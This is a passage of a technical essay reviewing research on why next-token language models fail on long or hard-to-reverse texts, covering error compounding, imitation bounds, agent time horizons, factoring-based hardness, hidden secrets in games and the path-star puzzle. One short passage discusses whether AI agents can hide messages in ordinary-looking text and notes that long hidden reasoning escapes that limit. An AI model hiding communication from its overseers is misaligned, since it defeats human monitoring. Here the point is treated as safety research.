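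To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with their own, varying the proportion that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more errors they added to the history, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

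Self-conditioning begins after the first mistake and makes recovery harder, which is a problem for the two-state model. It has little bearing on LeCun's formula, which gives the probability of a run with no mistakes and so depends only on how the language model behaves after a correct history.

It was also avoidable. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer, were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each turn afresh. For models without thinking, deleting older turns from the prefix helped, though this works only if the task doesn't depend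 on them. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up context and contained errors.

In a separate test, the models received many words at once and had to return the final sum. When they had to answer immediately, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words. When allowed to reason first, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate and never corrected any, it could make only about one error per 10,000 additions to reach that accuracy, and each addition may take several tokens.

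Adding numbers is very different from real work, so Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three tests of AI agents. They judged that something like self-conditioning played a part in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They caution that it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in these tasks was a mistake.

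### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

A model's own output can also mislead it even without an obvious error. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with a game in which one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records of the expert's games don't include that knowledge, so a model trained on them learns that players open each box half the time and always find the prize.

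When the model plays, it opens box 1 with probability 0.5, as the expert did, and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because in the records anyone who opened box 1 knew the prize was there. The model chooses without that information, so its real chance is one half. The researchers call this mistaken certainty self-delusion.

Their solution is to have the model treat its own actions as interventions, meaning choices that provide no evidence about what was already true. Opening box 1 then leaves the probability that the prize is there at 0.5, while seeing a frog still counts as evidence. Ortega and colleagues show that suitable training signals can teach a model to make this distinction.

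Learning from one's own words is harmless when nothing outside the text has settled the matter, as in the reply to a job offer. After a system has written "Great", it is right to raise the probability that the letter is an acceptance. But the location of the prize is settled outside the text, and so is a historical date. Authors who state a date have usually looked it up, so after a language model writes a date, it becomes more confident that the date is correct, even if it only guessed.

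This also limits what the chain rule shows about agents. Replacing an agent with another that has the same policy leaves the response probabilities unchanged only if the original agent used no relevant information from outside the recorded history. A copy of the expert opens each box as often as the expert did but finds a frog half the time. The problem goes away if the model has the information the expert had, for instance when the source for the date is in the prompt.

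### What theory predicts for imitators

Teacher forcing trains a model to imitate writers by continuing texts as they did. Researchers in imitation learning, who train systems to copy an expert's recorded actions, had already studied what happens when an imitator strays from the expert's path. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the imitator's losses can grow with the square of the task's length.

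The square comes from adding up the steps that each error can spoil. Let ε be the imitator's chance of an error at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and suppose that after an error it never returns to that path. An error at step t of a task with T steps then ruins roughly T − t steps, and the expected total loss is about εT²/2 when εT is small. If ε is 0.001, the imitator loses on average about 5 steps out of 100 but about 19 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. This is a worst case in which the error rate stays the same however long the task is and no mistake is ever repaired.

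One solution is to train the imitator on situations it gets itself into. In the DAgger algorithm, the imitator acts and the expert indicates what the imitator should have done at each point. The total loss then grows only in proportion to length, as long as a single wrong action adds little loss when the expert takes over afterwards. Reinforcement learning also trains a language model on its own output, but with a score instead of an expert's correction.

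Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the losses need not grow with the square of the length even for a system that only sees the expert's recordings. They studied training with the logarithmic penalty that language models use. Their main result for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation is that the imitator loses at most about

R × log(number of candidate policies) / (number of demonstrations)

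Here R is the largest total reward the task can give, and the candidate policies are the ones the learner chooses among. The formula leaves out a constant factor and doesn't depend on the length of the task. With a million candidates, the logarithm is about 14, so 1,400 demonstrations bring the loss to around 1% of R for both short and long tasks.

This is possible because the penalty adds up over the whole demonstration, and a longer demonstration gives the learner more steps to learn from. What training controls is the imitator's chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the task. If that chance is about 10% for tasks of every length, the error rate per step must be about 0.1/n, and

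(1 − 0.1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.90

for any n. LeCun's formula then gives a success rate of 90% at every length, because the error rate shrinks as the task grows.

The result holds only under demanding conditions. The network must be able to imitate the expert's policy exactly. It must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and see everything the expert acts on, which rules out the hidden prize. The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If the reward can grow with the length of the task, the loss grows in proportion to that length. The analysis also covers only tasks as long as the demonstrations, so it doesn't apply to a model that has learned from short texts and has to write a long one.

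Human writers don't always continue a text in the same way. Foster and colleagues prove that when experts vary like this, error must sometimes grow with the square of the length if the total reward grows with the length of the task. The growth is only linear if mistakes are easy enough to recover from. In their experiments, a simulated walker and an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks. Small language models also did about equally well at different lengths, although Foster and colleagues describe those results as more nuanced.

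### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The research organization METR measures how often AI agents complete tasks that take skilled people anywhere from seconds to many hours. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) noticed that a simple rule fitted the results reasonably well: an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute that a person would need for the task. Under this rule, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success.

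If the rule holds, an agent's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times its 50% time horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

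Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with one more parameter, k. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. If T is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)ᵏ, which gives:

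| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

On tasks eight times as long as those they complete half the time, agents should succeed more than 20 times as often as a constant error rate would predict. On short tasks, they should succeed less often than it would predict. It is harder to estimate how long a task agents can complete with very high reliability. For a 99% success rate, Hamilton's curve gives a task length one-twentieth of that from METR's own curve, and Ord doesn't think the data are sufficient to choose between the two curves.

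A failure rate that falls over time could mean that agents recover from mistakes, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Attempts at hard tasks tend to fail early, so the attempts still going are mostly at easy ones, and the average failure rate falls even if the rate for each task is constant. Ord had pointed out this possibility in 2025. The measurements are also in minutes of human work, so they don't give the error rate per token. They do show that extending a constant failure rate to much longer tasks would have underestimated these agents.

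### Errors that nothing can undo

Even when a system can recover from most errors, its chance of success still declines exponentially if some errors are fatal. Suppose the two-state system goes wrong at 1% of tokens, as before, but one error in a hundred is irreparable, like deleting the only copy of a file. The chance of having avoided a fatal error then falls to one half after about 7,600 tokens, compared with 69 when every error was fatal. By 76,000 tokens it is about one in a thousand.

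LeCun's argument is sound for errors that the model can't correct afterward, such as sending a wrong email, if they keep occurring at a steady rate. Longer tasks then require either fewer of these errors per step or a way to catch or undo them, such as backups, tests or a person who approves important actions.

The same arithmetic applies to systems that don't write one token at a time. LeCun proposes replacing language models with systems that search for a whole sequence of actions before carrying it out. If a robot built this way had a perfect plan of 200 movements but a 1% chance of an irreparable slip at each one, it would also finish only 13% of the time.

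## Which texts are hard to produce in reading order?

The chain rule factors any distribution over texts into next-token conditionals, but those conditionals can be slow to compute. A program can produce some kinds of text in a fraction of a second, even though working out each next token from the prefix would take longer than anyone could wait.

### Printing the product before the factors

In a text made of lines such as "10403 = 101 × 103", where each number is one token, the easy way to write a line is to choose two primes and multiply them. The writer then chooses the primes before knowing the product, even though the product comes first on the page.

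A system that writes from left to right without private state can begin the same way. It picks 101 and 103, multiplies them and prints 10403. But it has printed only the product, so at the next token it no longer has the primes and must recover them by factoring. This is easy for 10403, because dividing by each prime in turn finds 101 on the 26th try.

Suppose that each prime has 300 digits. Choosing them is still quick, because roughly one in 690 numbers of that size is prime and computers can test whether a number is prime without factoring it. Recovering them from the product by trial division is infeasible, since there are about 10²⁹⁷ primes to try. Faster methods exist, but none that is publicly known could factor such a product on ordinary computers. The conditional distribution after the product is nevertheless very simple, because it puts all the probability on the smaller prime.

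Cao and Vempala formalize the problem using texts of the form "The prime factors of m are p × q", padded to n characters, where p and q are random primes with n/4 digits each. They assume that, once the primes are long enough, no polynomial-time algorithm factors their product more than 1% of the time. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as n³.

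An ordinary program can produce these texts with exactly the right probabilities in polynomial time, but for long enough texts, any autoregressive model is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the right distribution. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts, so a distance of 1 means they don't overlap. The proof uses the model to factor m by giving it the prompt "The prime factors of m are" and reading the continuation. If the model had roughly the right distribution, this would factor m more often than is possible under the assumption that factoring is hard.

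The result depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. It also doesn't give a length at which a particular model would start to fail.

### A single probability that solves a hard problem

Satisfiability, like factoring, is a source of such texts. It is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds a correct choice quickly, and most researchers believe that there is none. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) defines an artificial language in which each text is a formula followed by a choice of values that makes it true, written as 1s and 0s.

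We can add a variable b to the formula "exactly one of x and y is true" to get "b is false, or exactly one of x and y is true", and list b's value first. If b is 0 (false), all four choices of x and y work, and if b is 1 (true), two do. The language gives every valid choice the same probability, so the first digit after the new formula is 1 with probability 2/6. In general, this probability is 0 exactly when the original formula has no solution. A model that computed this one next-token probability correctly for every formula could therefore solve every satisfiability problem.

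Lin and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a model can compute these probabilities in polynomial time only if its number of parameters grows faster than any fixed power of the text's length, enough to store the answers in a table. More data or computing power during training doesn't change this. They also prove a similar result for a language in which every string has some chance of appearing and the model only has to get within a constant factor of the right values, so the difficulty doesn't depend on telling zero from a tiny probability.

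An energy-based model can easily represent the satisfiability language because it scores finished texts, and a finished text is quick to check. However, producing a text from such a model may be slow.

The proof assumes that the system can compute the probability of each next token, as a standard network does. But drawing a token at random can be easier than calculating its probability. For example, multiplying two random 300-digit primes gives a random sample from the set of such products, with exactly the right probabilities. Yet there is no known quick way to tell whether a given 600-digit number is such a product, which calculating its probability would reveal.

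### Samplers with little or no memory

Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, drop this assumption. They study "sequential samplers", which have a separate circuit for each token. Each circuit reads the whole prefix, uses fresh random bits, and outputs the next token along with k bits of private state for the next circuit. If k is 0, the sampler is stateless, like a standard language model. The circuits must be of polynomial size, but there is no other restriction on how they work or how they were found, so the limits hold for any architecture and training method.

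Stateless samplers also fail at factoring, as Gabriel Wu pointed out in a 2023 blog post. Arnon and colleagues extend his example to all one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose each text consists of f(x) followed by x, where f is a one-way function and x is chosen at random. If a stateless sampler could produce such texts with nearly the right probabilities, anyone could reverse f by giving the sampler f(x) as a prefix and letting it continue. It is easy to write x first and f(x) second. A system that can insert text can also easily write x first and then put f(x) in front of it.

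Arnon and colleagues use two measures of uncertainty to describe exactly which distributions a stateless sampler can produce. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token really is, in bits. Pseudoentropy measures how uncertain it can appear to an observer who has seen the prefix but has limited computing power. Building on work by Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng, they show that an efficient stateless sampler can come close to a distribution if and only if the difference between the two measures, added up over the whole text, is small.

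The difference between pseudoentropy and entropy is large for a pseudorandom generator, a program used in encryption that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose it turns a 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits. The seed determines the whole string, so the string has at most 128 bits of entropy. But each bit looks like a coin toss to anyone who can't work out the seed, so the pseudoentropy is about 1,000 bits and the difference is at least about 872. An ordinary program produces the string easily because it keeps the seed in memory.

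### What private state is worth

A sampler with k bits of state can be in 2ᵏ possible states. Arnon and colleagues show that a stateless sampler can imitate it by inferring the state from the prefix each time it needs a token:

1. It runs the original sampler's first step many times and keeps the states from the runs that produced the text's actual first token.
2. It draws new states from a distribution estimated from those it kept, runs the second step from each, and again keeps the states from runs that match the text. It continues in this way to the end of the prefix.
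3. It draws a state from the final estimate and runs the original's next step from it to get the new token.

The computation required grows roughly as 2ᵏ, where k is the number of bits of private state. The writer who decides whether to accept a job offer has one bit, so a machine can replace her memory by tracking the odds on two plans. With 20 bits there are about a million states, and with the 128-bit seed there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The computation also grows with vocabulary size and the cube of the text's length, so the method proves that imitation is possible but is not a practical design.

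The researchers also prove that estimating an unknown distribution of states from independent samples takes a number of samples proportional to 2ᵏ. They note that this doesn't rule out a more efficient stateless imitation that works differently. Many large plans are also easy to infer. If a novelist makes 30 yes-or-no decisions and each affects a different chapter, a system can track 30 separate probabilities instead of a billion combinations. Private state is hard to replace when its parts jointly determine the text in a way that is hard to reverse, as the bits of a seed do.

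### Compression in dictionary order

Compression gives another way to describe the texts that are easy to write in reading order. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove that a good next-token model is equivalent to a good monotone compressor, meaning one whose codes have the same dictionary order as the texts. Like Lin and colleagues, they consider models that can compute their next-token probabilities efficiently.

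The language of four sentences shows how to get from a model to a compressor. Put the sentences in alphabetical order and give each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. Then give each sentence a string of bits that, read as a binary fraction, picks out a point within its stretch:

| Sentence | Probability | Stretch of the line | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats purr | 0.10 | 0 to 0.10 | 00001 |
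| cats sleep | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 010 |
| dogs bark | 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 101 |
| dogs sleep | 0.15 | 0.85 to 1 | 1110 |

This standard technique is called arithmetic coding. It gives a text with probability p a code of at most −log₂ p + 2 bits, so the average code length exceeds the model's average loss in bits by at most 2. That difference is small for a text that takes thousands of bits.

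The other direction works because a monotone compressor preserves dictionary order. Texts with the same prefix are adjacent in a dictionary, so their codes are adjacent too. The two sentences that begin with "cats" take up the interval from 0 to 0.40, and the length of that interval is the probability of "cats". "Cats purr" takes up a quarter of the interval, so the probability of "purr" after "cats" is 0.25. A program can find each end of an interval by repeated halving, which takes about 1,000 steps for 1,000-bit codes instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

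This method fails if the compressor's codes don't preserve the order of the texts. A good compressor for lines like "10403 = 101 × 103" would store only the two primes, since multiplying them gives the product. Its codes would then follow the order of the primes, which scatters the lines whose products begin with the same digits. Mazor and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, there is a distribution that some efficient compressor shortens to the theoretical minimum but that every efficient next-token model predicts badly. The model's excess loss grows at least in proportion to the text's length.

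### Secrets that the model has not fixed

Private state also matters in the game of 20 questions. With 1,000 possible objects, the secret is only about 10 bits, so a stateless system could imitate the player's answers with a modest amount of computation. But it couldn't privately choose a random object and remember it.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove this for chatbots that see only the public conversation. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached "_at", with "cat" and "hat" both still possible, and the player guesses C. The host must say yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "hat". A chatbot hosting the game has the same information in both cases, so it is equally likely to say yes in each and can't be reliably correct for both words.

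The theorem rules out only chatbots whose secret word could have been different after the same conversation. A chatbot can still always pick "piano", or derive a word from the user's greeting by a fixed rule, because it will get the same word every time it rereads the conversation.

To test real systems, Baldelli and colleagues stopped a game partway through and copied it several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that still fitted the clues. The model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to all the others. They ran the same test with a simulated patient, where the secret was a disease and the player asked about symptoms. Ordinary chat models failed whatever their size, and so did four systems that store facts from the conversation and retrieve them later. Some models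 confirmed several words, some denied the word they had revealed and confirmed another, and some denied every word.

As in the number-guessing game, a model can fail this test without contradicting itself within a conversation. If 10 equally likely words were left, a flawless stateless player would say yes to the revealed word with probability 0.1 and no to all nine others with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so it would pass about 4% of the time.

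*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's consistency within a single game. The model picked a noun from a list of 80 to 100 words and answered up to 20 yes-or-no questions about it, losing only if an answer contradicted its earlier ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro completed 95.5% of its games without a contradiction, the cheaper Flash 91.2%, and the cheapest, Flash-Lite, 82.5%. Specifying a word from such a list takes less than 7 bits, so the models had few possibilities to keep track of, yet they still contradicted themselves in 4.5% to 17.5% of games.

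For a medical student questioning a simulated patient, a contradiction within the conversation is a greater danger than the lack of a fixed secret. The lack of a secret matters more when someone compares copies of a conversation, or when choosing late gives the system an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a chatbot that says it has chosen and then asks for the user's move will see that move before choosing its own.

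### Writing the choice down first

The simplest remedy is for the model to write its choice into the prefix, before the text that depends on it. If it first writes "101 and 103" in its chain of thought, it only has to multiply them to produce "10403 = 101 × 103". If it notes down "piano" as its secret before the first question, it can consult that note when it answers.

Working helps a model only if it comes before the answer. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden tokens at the start of a text allow a model to produce distributions it otherwise couldn't, while hidden tokens at the end add nothing. Suppose a model has to write logical formulas that have a solution. It can pick the true and false values first and then write a formula that they satisfy. If it wrote the formula first, it would need to know already that the formula had a solution, so writing the values afterwards wouldn't help.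 The drawback of hidden tokens at the start is that the probability of a finished formula becomes hard to calculate, because that means adding up all the hidden choices that could have led to it.

The system must also keep what it has written. Baldelli and colleagues point out that standard chat interfaces discard a model's hidden reasoning after each reply. A reasoning model may think of a word when the game begins, but the word is gone by the first guess. They document this failure in ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5). Keeping all the hidden reasoning solves the problem but quickly uses up the context. They restored consistency by instead having the system keep a short private note, which it updates each turn and adds to the next prompt.

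A hidden chain of thought is in effect a large private state. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of ten thousand can hold about 13,000 bits. Arnon and colleagues show that agents with very little private state, and no secret agreed in advance, can't use public-key methods to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Their result doesn't cover agents with a long hidden chain of thought, which weakens the safety benefit they derive from their limits.

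### More steps for each answer

Writing out its working gives a model more computation as well as memory. A transformer with 100 layers can apply at most 100 layers in sequence to produce one token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of working, each one feeds into the computation of the next, so the answer can depend on a chain of up to 100,000 layers. Kambhampati is therefore right that a model spends the same time on every token, but it can spend more time on an answer by writing more working first.

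Researchers can represent this by letting a model emit empty symbols. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2024) explains that these symbols don't appear in the finished text, so the model can compute for more steps than the text has symbols. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) considers a model that reads a limited number of symbols at a time but adds each new one to the end of a sequence that can grow without limit. The paper claims that this loop can carry out any computation a computer can.

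That claim assumes the model can write out unlimited working, but some tasks need far more than is practical. If a user asks for the factors of 10403, a model can find them by writing out trial divisions by the first 26 primes. If the user supplies the product of two 300-digit primes, the same method would take about 10²⁹⁷ lines. The model can't avoid this by choosing the primes first, because the user has already fixed the product.

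### How much ordinary writing looks like this?

Some everyday texts put results before the work that produces them. A report's summary gives the total cost before the sections that calculate it, and a paper's abstract states findings that come pages later. A model that writes the summary without reasoning first has to do the whole calculation within those few tokens or guess, and a wrong guess carries through the rest of the report. People avoid this by writing the summary last, and a model can do the same by drafting the body in its reasoning first.

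A detective story also has early passages that depend on a later one, but the hidden choice is small. Picking the culprit from eight suspects takes three bits of information, and a system that rereads the clues can track the odds on each suspect. Most projects are more like the detective story than the factoring example, because people build them from outlines, notes and drafts that record the important decisions. Software is similar, since the existing files show most of the design.

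Tasks that rely on a problem being hard to reverse, such as encrypting a message or setting a puzzle with a single hidden solution, are closer to the factoring example. A model can do many of these by choosing the key or the solution in its reasoning before it writes the answer, or by running an ordinary program that does so. When someone else has already set the hard part, for example by giving the model a large number to factor, a planner that could write in any order would have to do the same computation.

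## Can training on the next token fail to teach a model to look ahead?

Standard training may fail to teach a model some next-token predictions that are easy to compute. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle to show this in 2024, using models that were small for the time. This failure differs from the case of factoring the product of two 300-digit primes, which no training method could teach a model to do because no known program could do it.

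### One decision at the start

A path-star graph consists of several paths that leave the same point and never meet again. Each point has a number. The model receives the links between points in random order, along with a start and a destination, and has to write out the route.

Suppose two roads leave place 40. One runs 40 → 8 → 25 → 61 and the other runs 40 → 17 → 3 → 92. The prompt lists the segments as

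8→25, 40→17, 3→92, 25→61, 40→8, 17→3

and asks for the route from 40 to 61. The answer is 40, 8, 25, 61.

The only choice is between 8 and 17. Both are next to 40, so the model has to work out the later part of the route before it can write the first step. The easiest way is to work backwards from 61. The segment that ends at 61 starts at 25, and the one that ends at 25 starts at 8. After 8, the model only has to look up which segment comes next.

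### Why the training signal disappears

Under teacher forcing, the prefix contains the correct earlier tokens. When the model learns to predict 25, the 8 is already in the prefix, so the model only needs to find "8→25" in the list and copy the second number. It can get from 25 to 61 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

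Without the shortcut, the later tokens could have taught the model to work backwards. Predicting 25 without seeing 8 takes one backward step from 61, and practicing that would help the model learn to predict 8, which takes two. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only its prediction of the first step is still penalized.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this step is very hard to learn on its own, because the model must get a whole chain of operations right before its predictions improve. If there are 10 candidate operations for each of four backward steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations works, and getting three of the four right is no better than guessing. They claim that, under certain assumptions, learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps, but they give only an informal argument for this. However, they note that if the model already tends to repeat the same operation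 at every step, as this puzzle requires, it has only 10 possibilities to try.

The average penalty can also be misleadingly low. With two roads to choose from, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest incurs a penalty of one bit for the guess and none for the other steps. On a route with 19 places after the start, that averages about 0.05 bits per token, even though half of the model's routes end in the wrong place.

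### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples for each shape of graph, labeling the places with numbers from a set of 100. GPT-Mini, a small transformer, and Mamba, a recurrent model, were trained from scratch. The third model, GPT-2 large, was a transformer that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan then tested the models on new graphs of the same shape.

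The table gives the share of complete routes that GPT-2 large got right. Path lengths include the start.

| Roads | Places per path | Guessing | Standard training | Route written backwards | Answer hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
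| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

With standard training, GPT-Mini and Mamba did no better than guessing either. Except on graphs with 20 roads, the models reproduced their training answers perfectly, so they had memorized the first steps without learning how to find them.

Writing the route backwards turns every step into a lookup. All three models then learned the task almost perfectly, except for the two smaller ones on graphs with 20 roads.

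The last column shows results for teacherless training, which replaces the correct earlier tokens with identical placeholders so that the model has to predict the whole route from the map. GPT-2 large learned the later places first, as expected if it was working backwards. But GPT-Mini learned only the easiest graph and Mamba learned none, and in most of the failed cases the models could not even fit the training data.

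Further tests narrowed down the cause. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that road to its end almost every time, whatever the destination. When they supplied the correct first step, GPT-Mini almost always finished the route, even on paths of length 40. The accumulating errors that LeCun describes therefore played little part. GPT-2 large also failed when it had to predict only the first step, which suggests that the shortcut does its harm by leaving the model nothing but the first step to learn from, rather than by making that step harder.

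Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect something similar happens with fiction. In a story about a friend who turns out to be a double agent, a model could learn to explain the betrayal from the earlier pages without learning to prepare for it. They haven't tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

### Is the puzzle really about planning?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), Arvid Frydenlund of the University of Toronto repeated the experiment with two million examples, and his models still failed. When he put the question before the map and kept each road's segments in order, a standard text-generating transformer learned the task in every run on maps with up to five roads. This version is much easier because the model can find the first step by counting back a fixed number of positions from the destination. He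 also proved that such a transformer can represent a solution to the shuffled version, so the problem is in learning it.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) then found several ways to teach the shuffled version to small transformers of this kind. One was to let the question name any place along the road, not just the end. The model then needs only one backward step to find 8 if the question names 25, and two if it names 61. Training on roads of different lengths also worked, as did randomly hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier tokens.

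All of these methods keep next-token prediction. The first two also leave the shortcut available, so removing it can't be essential. Frydenlund concludes that the original puzzle lacks a series of easier problems leading up to the hard one.

He also doubts that the difficulty comes from planning. In one experiment, the model first had to list the first and last places of every road in a fixed order, which involves no choice between roads. It learned which place to list first but not which place lay at the other end of the same road, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. This suggests that the hard part is piecing together a shuffled chain within the network. Choosing a route also requires this, but it isn't what people usually mean by planning.

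These results show that next-token training can teach the puzzle. However, every method stopped working as the roads became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund notes that other researchers had similar trouble with more general graphs.

### Learning the map by heart

In the original puzzle, every prompt contains a new map. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models on a single very large path-star graph. Some training examples paired a place with one of its neighbours, so that the models memorized every segment. Others gave the end of a road and the full route to it from the centre. The paper then tested the models on routes left out of the training data.

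Both transformers and Mamba models succeeded, even on very large graphs. The first step still depended on the far end of the path, and a model that had memorized the segments could still look up every later step.

The explanation seems to lie in how the models stored the map. They represented each place as a list of numbers, and training gave nearby places similar lists, even if those places had never appeared together in an example. A model could then find the right first step by comparing each possible one with the destination. If the lists had served only as names, finding that step would have taken a long chain of lookups.

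Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why training produces this arrangement. On large graphs, training also had to include each segment in both directions. The evidence so far comes from artificial tasks, and results on similar reasoning in ordinary language have been mixed. Still, the path-star failure may matter more for relationships that first appear in the prompt than for those a model learned in training.

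### When the punchline comes last

The joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." works because "sneakers" links shoes to spies. Its writer probably thought of that word before writing the question. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces several artificial tasks built around this kind of lookahead. In one, a model memorizes which children belong to which parents and then has to name two children followed by the parent they share.

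The natural method is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. With 10 parents that have 50 children each, this requires learning 500 links. But under teacher forcing, the model sees both children before it predicts the parent, so it can simply look up the parent from the children. It then has to learn which children can follow which, and there are 10 × 50 × 49 = 24,500 ordered pairs.

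The researchers measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. For Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, combining standard training with teacherless training raised this share nearly fivefold on the two tasks that used memorized graphs. With standard training alone, most of the model's failures were repeats of training examples. Much smaller transformers gained little or nothing from teacherless training.

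Next-token training breaks down completely on the path-star puzzle but not on these tasks, where it needs more data. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. In their tests on news summaries, teacherless training made the output of larger models only slightly more varied.

Putting a meaningless random string in front of every training example was a simpler change that also helped. The trained model could then give a new answer when given a new random string, even if it always chose the most likely token. The researchers don't fully understand why this works, but they suggest that the string may lead the model to settle on one idea before it starts writing. The string would then act like the hidden tokens at the start of a text that Lin and colleagues studied.

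### What the lowest possible loss guarantees

Cao and Vempala prove a result that seems to suggest the opposite. It concerns any test that reads part of a real text and a k-token continuation, then accepts or rejects the continuation. For example, the test might check whether the continuation contains a correct calculation. They compare how often the test rejects the real continuation with how often it rejects one written by the model.

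The theorem concerns recurrent networks with the lowest next-token loss possible for their size and running time. At suitable sizes, any test within a chosen limit on size and running time rejects the network's continuations almost as often as it rejects real ones. The two rates differ by at most a chosen amount ε, averaged over all positions in the text. The required network size depends on k, ε and the size of the test, but not on the length of the text.

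The proof uses the construction described earlier, which lowers the probability of stretches that a test rejects. If a test can tell the model's output from real text by more than ε, the construction gives a slightly larger network whose average loss per token is lower by more than ε²/4k. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the number of such gains is limited. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, there can be at most about 37,000. If a developer picks a size at random from a list ten times as long, there is at least a 90% chance that the next size up brings no such gain, in which case no test of the kind described can tell the network's output from real text by more than ε.

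The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers recurrent networks, not transformers.
- It assumes that training finds the network with the lowest expected loss over the whole distribution of texts. It doesn't show that any practical method finds this network or how many examples that would take.
- The bound on running time grows exponentially with k, because the construction considers every possible continuation of k tokens. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is around 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the running time allowed for the test, even if the unspecified constant in the exponent is only 1. Cao and Vempala think that some such cost is unavoidable for certain texts, such as those that require factoring.
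- Each test starts from a real prefix, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens after the model has written more than k tokens of its own.
- Because ε is an average over positions, a model could fail at one crucial word in every thousand and still pass with ε = 0.001. Making ε ten times smaller raises the bound on the network's size by a factor of 10,000.

### Why the two results are compatible

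A short program can check whether a route follows the map and ends at the destination, so the theorem covers tests for the path-star puzzle. A model that guesses between two roads has a loss of one bit per route, compared with zero for a model that solves the puzzle. If the permitted networks include one that solves it, a network that guesses doesn't have the lowest loss.

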